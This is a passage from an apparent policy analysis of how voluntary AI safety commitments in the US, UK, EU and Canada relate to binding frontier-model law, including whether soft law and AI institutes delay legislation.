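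*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. The report finds that the state bills closest to existing industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement from the vetoed California bill.

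Voluntary practice seems to help binding law arrive, partly by showing that a duty is workable. It also tends to determine what the law requires. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the state requires one, and gains if its rivals must bear the same cost. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for changes. Anthropic's own proposal was among the lightest of the nine texts.

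Illinois is an exception. According to CSIS, its new law requires evaluation by outsiders, a requirement that lawmakers removed from both the California and New York bills. If companies accept it without much trouble, hardening could go beyond what they were already doing.

Even the weaker laws are better than pledges alone. Rost assessed several governance systems on six dimensions, including whether they would hold up if one part failed. Rost rated the voluntary commitments as failing on four dimensions, and the EU's AI Act as failing on none and adequate on three.

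### Pledges that stayed voluntary

Britain is the clearest case in which early voluntary measures have not been enough to produce a law. It hosted the first summit, co-chaired the second and built the best-known institute, but the promised AI bill lapsed and the October clause is not yet law.

In the United States, the binding reporting duty came only three months after the White House pledges, much faster than the safety frameworks became law, but it lasted about a year. Wang and colleagues also mention Canada's 2023 voluntary code for generative AI, which was meant to fill the gap until Parliament passed an AI bill. That bill died in January 2025.

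People can easily overestimate how often soft law becomes binding, because they remember the cases where it did. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites an examination of more than 600 AI soft-law programmes and a separate collection of more than 1,400 AI standards. It doesn't report how many of these programmes and standards became law, but only a handful of jurisdictions have binding rules for frontier models.

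The cases also suggest that practices become binding more readily than institutions gain legal powers. None of the bodies in the first table that began without powers has gained any. The UN Atomic Energy Commission closed without them, and the British and American institutes still depend on consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew a great deal, but it started with a small set of binding powers. The AI institutes are only three years old, so this could change, but the record so far gives little reason to expect a new advisory body to become a regulator.

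*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out voluntary codes unless following one creates a formal presumption that a company is complying with a law already in force. This strict test excludes the Seoul commitments and codes issued in anticipation of a future law. The EU's code comes much closer to passing, since the European Commission presents it as a way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. A critic could reasonably give partial credit to a voluntary text linked to an existing law in this way, but none to one that only anticipates a law.

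### Whether voluntary measures delay law

Some writers think soft law can hinder binding law. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the researcher Ben Wagner's warning about "ethics washing", in which companies talk about ethics to avoid regulation. It says voluntary principles can inspire lawmakers but should not distract from the possible need for law. In *Hard v. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack show that hard and soft international law often work against each other, whereas most scholars had treated them as alternatives or complements. For example, a government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a softer text elsewhere and appeal to that instead.

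The best evidence of delay in AI governance comes from the EU. The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail on high-risk systems to standards bodies, whose committee members come largely from industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the standards were late, and that this was a key factor in the EU's decision to postpone the duties on these systems. Lawmakers had foreseen that the standards process might fail, and the law allows the Commission to write binding specifications if it does. But the delay in a process dominated by industry still gave companies more than a year's relief from the duties.

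The delay may not have been deliberate. Writing technical standards for a new technology is slow, and academics and civil society groups often lack the money or awareness to take part. The delay came from making a binding duty depend on a largely private process, not from using voluntary measures in general. The duties on frontier models also relied on a voluntary code, but the Commission's powers to enforce them still arrived on schedule.

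The evidence that AI institutes delay law is much weaker. China made its rules, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before either had an institute. California legislated without one. Britain and the US federal government founded institutes and passed no general law on frontier models. This pattern fits the theory that an institute reduces the pressure on ministers to legislate. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that governments passed a law if they wanted one and had the votes, and otherwise founded an institute.

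Some of the British evidence goes against the theory. The parliamentary committee that demanded binding powers in November 2026 praised the institute's work and cited its lack of powers as an argument for legislation. The institute's loss of early access in September also gave supporters of legislation their best recent example. They would have had neither argument if Britain had never tried the voluntary approach, although a government that had legislated in 2024 wouldn't have needed them.
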